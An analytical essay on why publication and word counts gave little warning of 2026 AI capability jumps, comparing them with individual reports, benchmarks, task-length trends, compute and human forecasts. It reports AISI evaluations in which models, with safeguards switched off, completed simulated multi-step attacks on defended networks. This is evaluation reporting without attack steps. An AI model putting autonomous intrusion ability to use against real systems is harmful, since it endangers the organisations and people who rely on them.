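The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests whether AI models can break into simulated company networks. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

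AISI then built harder ranges, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models had beaten the hardest one, which had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary user could do with them.

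AI improved just as fast at mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems on one day in October. The model fully solved 63% of the problems and solved special cases of another 27%. Leech and colleagues recall that five years earlier, AI systems had struggled with simple primary-school word problems. Later in October, OpenAI announced three more results in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. They included a result on the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space is needed to turn a needle, and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how hard certain logic problems are for computers.

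No published count of papers, news articles or searches appears to have given advance notice of either change. The warnings came from individual documents, such as AISI's April report, which appeared seven months before its November tests of Zero Energy. However, success against a weak network gave little indication of how soon an attack on a well-defended one would succeed.

In mathematics, OpenAI had announced earlier that its system could solve 45% of the open problems it attempted. The announcement pointed in the right direction but was a poor guide to the size of the October release, in which the model produced results on 372 of about 4,000 problems (9%). The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the earlier work used far more computing per problem.

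### Why the counts gave so little warning

Publication delay takes up much of the available time. Kostikova and colleagues preferred arXiv to academic journals for fast-moving subjects because papers often appear there months before formal publication. Even an independent evaluation published within three weeks of testing can appear after a model's launch. AISI had early access to GPT-6.2 Astra and, as Constantin reports, finished testing it on 13 November. OpenAI launched the model about a week later, and AISI published its findings on 1 December.

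The most useful texts may also never become public. Fan and colleagues note that OpenAI's 2023 technical paper on GPT-4 left out the model's design, hardware, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. Only ten of the mathematical results released in October 2026 came with the prompts OpenAI had used. A company's own staff see test results before analysts who count its publications can. In academic research, by contrast, people usually have to publish to get credit.

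A system can also improve greatly without anyone needing a new word for the change. GPT-2, from 2019, and GPT-3 both used the transformer design, but GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and GPT-3 had 175 billion. A program that counts words would find "transformer", "language model" and "parameters" in both papers and give little weight to the hundredfold increase in size.

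The same was true of hacking. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that models increasingly gain hacking skill as a by-product of general improvements in programming and working independently. If so, a search for papers on automated hacking would miss the work that produces the skill. In mathematics, one of the October proofs established that a large region contains no zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are distributed. Leech and colleagues report that the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Specialists would already have known nearly all of its vocabulary.

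When a new name appears, minimum-count thresholds delay its detection. The Emergence Score, for example, requires a term to appear over at least three years. "ChatGPT" first appeared in late 2022, so it could not have qualified before 2024. "GPT-3" could have qualified in 2022 at the earliest, but the full count for that year would not have been ready until after ChatGPT's release.

Lower thresholds would bring in more noise. Xian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News*, searched for news about language models by name and found 38,199 articles. Many had nothing to do with AI, partly because the search for Google's "PaLM" model also matched the word "palm". The researchers then required the company's name as well and removed duplicates and articles in other languages, which left 24,827. Their search covered news from 2018 onwards, but nobody in 2018 could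 have known to search for ChatGPT or PaLM. Concept networks have the same problem with concepts that have no node yet.

Yearly data are too coarse for changes that take months. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so the count for the first full year after its release was not complete until 13 months later. A yearly series would also give the same date to two events in 2026, when a model first beat AISI's weak network in the spring and others beat its hardest one in the autumn.

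Monthly or weekly counts would solve this last problem, but not the others. Xian and colleagues found spikes in news coverage that coincided with major AI developments and policy discussions, so more frequent counts would mainly have detected the same releases sooner.

AI may also make paper counts harder to interpret. A burst detector treats a sudden rise in papers as a sign that many researchers have turned to a subject, but OpenAI's 722 papers came from a model and appeared in a day. OpenAI later described such manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them. Such a surge shows what the model can already do, but is weak evidence of how many people are interested in the subject.

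### Who is speaking, and what they report

The case for text as an early signal is much better if one reads selected documents instead of counting all of them. In January 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which found that language models improve predictably as they grow. When neither data nor computing is the limiting factor, their formula is roughly

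loss = (*N*0/*N*)^0.076

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *N*0 is a constant, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. Going from GPT-2's size to GPT-3's multiplies the loss by

(1.5/175)^0.076 ≈ 0.70

which is a reduction of about 30%. Anyone who read the paper could have concluded that a much larger model would predict text noticeably better, and four months later OpenAI published one. In 2020 the writer Gwern Branwen also argued, in an essay called *The Scaling Hypothesis*, that larger networks would go on acquiring new abilities. Neither text would have stood out in a count of AI papers or posts.

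The formula forecast only the loss, though, not what a model with that loss could do. It gave no way to predict that a 30% reduction in loss would let a model perform new tasks from a few examples, as GPT-3 could, or that a chatbot built on such models would attract many users.

The table shows how much notice some individual documents gave.

| Document | Later event | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling laws, January 2020 | GPT-3, May 2020 | 4 months |
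| GPT-3 paper, May 2020 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 30 months |
| Reuters on "Strawberry", July 2024 | Preview of o1, September 2024 | 2 months |
| AISI on Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Zero Energy beaten, November 2026 | 7 months |

These lead times are better than those of the counts, but the documents are on the list because of what happened next. Studies of technologies that researchers chose only after they had spread have the same selection problem.

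Some warnings were false alarms. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 over concerns about misuse, then released it nine months later, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Expertise doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since Pedro Domingos's forecast about deep learning has been wrong so far.

OpenAI's warning about hacking held up better. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that early results were strong enough that it "cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time". Under its safety framework, a model is Critical if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. AISI's tests later supported that rating. A statement like this deserves more weight than an ordinary article because the company has tested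 the model and the rating creates obligations. But the company benefits when people think its models are powerful, so a forecaster would need to know how often such warnings prove justified.

No published study appears to have tested whether specialists' words predict capability jumps better than the volume of text does. Paluch's study of journalists comes closest to testing content instead of volume. Paluch measured the emotional tone of 14,752 US news and magazine articles from 2018 to 2024 and how positive the articles were about the future. Paluch registered the hypotheses in advance and compared the month before each of three releases (GPT-1, GPT-3 and ChatGPT) with the month after.

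Language about the future showed no reliable change around any of the three releases. The tone became more negative after GPT-3 but showed no overall change after the other two. Writing about the future became more positive over the whole period, so the slow trend was easier to detect than a response to any one release.

This gives little support to the idea that a change in how people write reveals a jump in capability. However, it doesn't test the stronger claim about specialists, and it covers reactions to releases rather than warnings of them. Paluch also searched only for "artificial intelligence" and acknowledges that this may have missed later articles that used "ChatGPT" or "generative AI" instead.

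A better study would collect every public statement of a particular type, such as each AI developer's assessment of an unreleased model, record what each one implied, and compare that with independent test results after a fixed period. The statements would have to predict those results more accurately than a forecast based on recent test scores, since specialists often know those scores when they write.

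### Benchmarks and task length

Test scores measure capability directly, but how much warning they give depends on how people set the tests. An all-or-nothing test can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, a model succeeds at each with the same probability *p*, and one failure ends the attempt. The chance of completing the attack is

*P* = *p*^32

| Success rate per step | Chance of completing all 32 |
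|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |
| 99.9% | 97% |

A model whose success rate per step rises from 90% to 99% goes from almost always failing a 32-step task to usually completing it. This is only an illustration, since real models can retry a failed step and some steps are much harder than others. But it explains why partial scores are a better early sign than the first complete success. On The Last Ones, Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Someone following the averages would have seen models getting closer before any of them completed the whole task.

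Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, used several difficulty levels to compare two of the models that AISI ran on Zero Energy. The scores below are from its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. FrontierCyber uses real software and hardware, and CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can carry out an attack from start to finish.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
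| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol had no successes, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. Irregular's tests also show a large improvement, but GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved some of the harder problems, and GPT-6 Astra still failed all the elite ones. A forecaster with only the Zero Energy results could have underestimated the older model and overestimated the newer one. Irregular's difficulty labels are rough, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard problems than on the easy ones.

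Forecasts based on partial scores can also fail, because they extend a trend that may change. In 2025, AISI estimated that open models, whose weights anyone can download and run, were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed models in hacking ability. It has since found a smaller gap. But AISI warns that the estimate doesn't predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

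METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, uses a measure that can continue rising after models have solved a particular test. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 METR reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs of a faster pace, closer to four months, from 2024. The choice between the two rates matters even over a short period. For the seven months between AISI's April report and its November tests, they give

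2^(7/7) = 2

2^(7/4) ≈ 3.4

A forecaster would therefore have expected models to handle tasks two to three and a half times as long. That forecast is a useful warning of general progress, and it can be made without guessing which words will become popular. But it doesn't predict whether a model will break into a particular network or prove a particular theorem, and a trend in software tasks may not hold for research mathematics.

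### Training compute

The amount of computing used to train a model was a good guide in the first episode. Its growth from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was public, and the scaling laws gave a reason to expect that growth to matter. This measure became less useful as companies stopped publishing the details, which OpenAI did with GPT-4.

Reasoning models weakened it further, because they also improve by using more computing when they answer. A forecaster who tracked only the size of training runs could have missed this source of progress. The October proofs took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing each, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000 per proof. That is too little computing for anyone outside the company to have noticed the work by tracking computing use.

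### Human forecasts

Professional AI forecasters and people who build AI tests have also been surprised. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of how well models would do on MATH, a set of school competition problems. The forecasters expected a best score of about 13% by June 2022, but Google's Minerva model reached 50%.

In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median forecast was 2030 among experts and 2035 among people with a record of accurate forecasting. Both groups knew of the same public trends. Reasoning models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, about five years earlier than the experts' median forecast and ten years earlier than the skilled forecasters'.

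AISI's staff knew more than either group because they had been testing the latest models for months. They spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy with those results in mind. After the models beat it at the first attempt, AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that they had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The result on the zeta function similarly surprised mathematicians. Leech and colleagues quote Calegari, who called it a strong intermediate result that "no one ever imagined" getting without a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis.

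All these forecasts were too late, as were most of the language models' dates in CUSP. But these examples come from the areas where progress was fastest, so they don't show that forecasters always expect AI progress too late. In the 2010s, for example, several carmakers promised driverless cars by about 2020, which was too early. Unlike nearly all the word counts, the forecasts named an ability and a date, which made it possible to measure how wrong they were.
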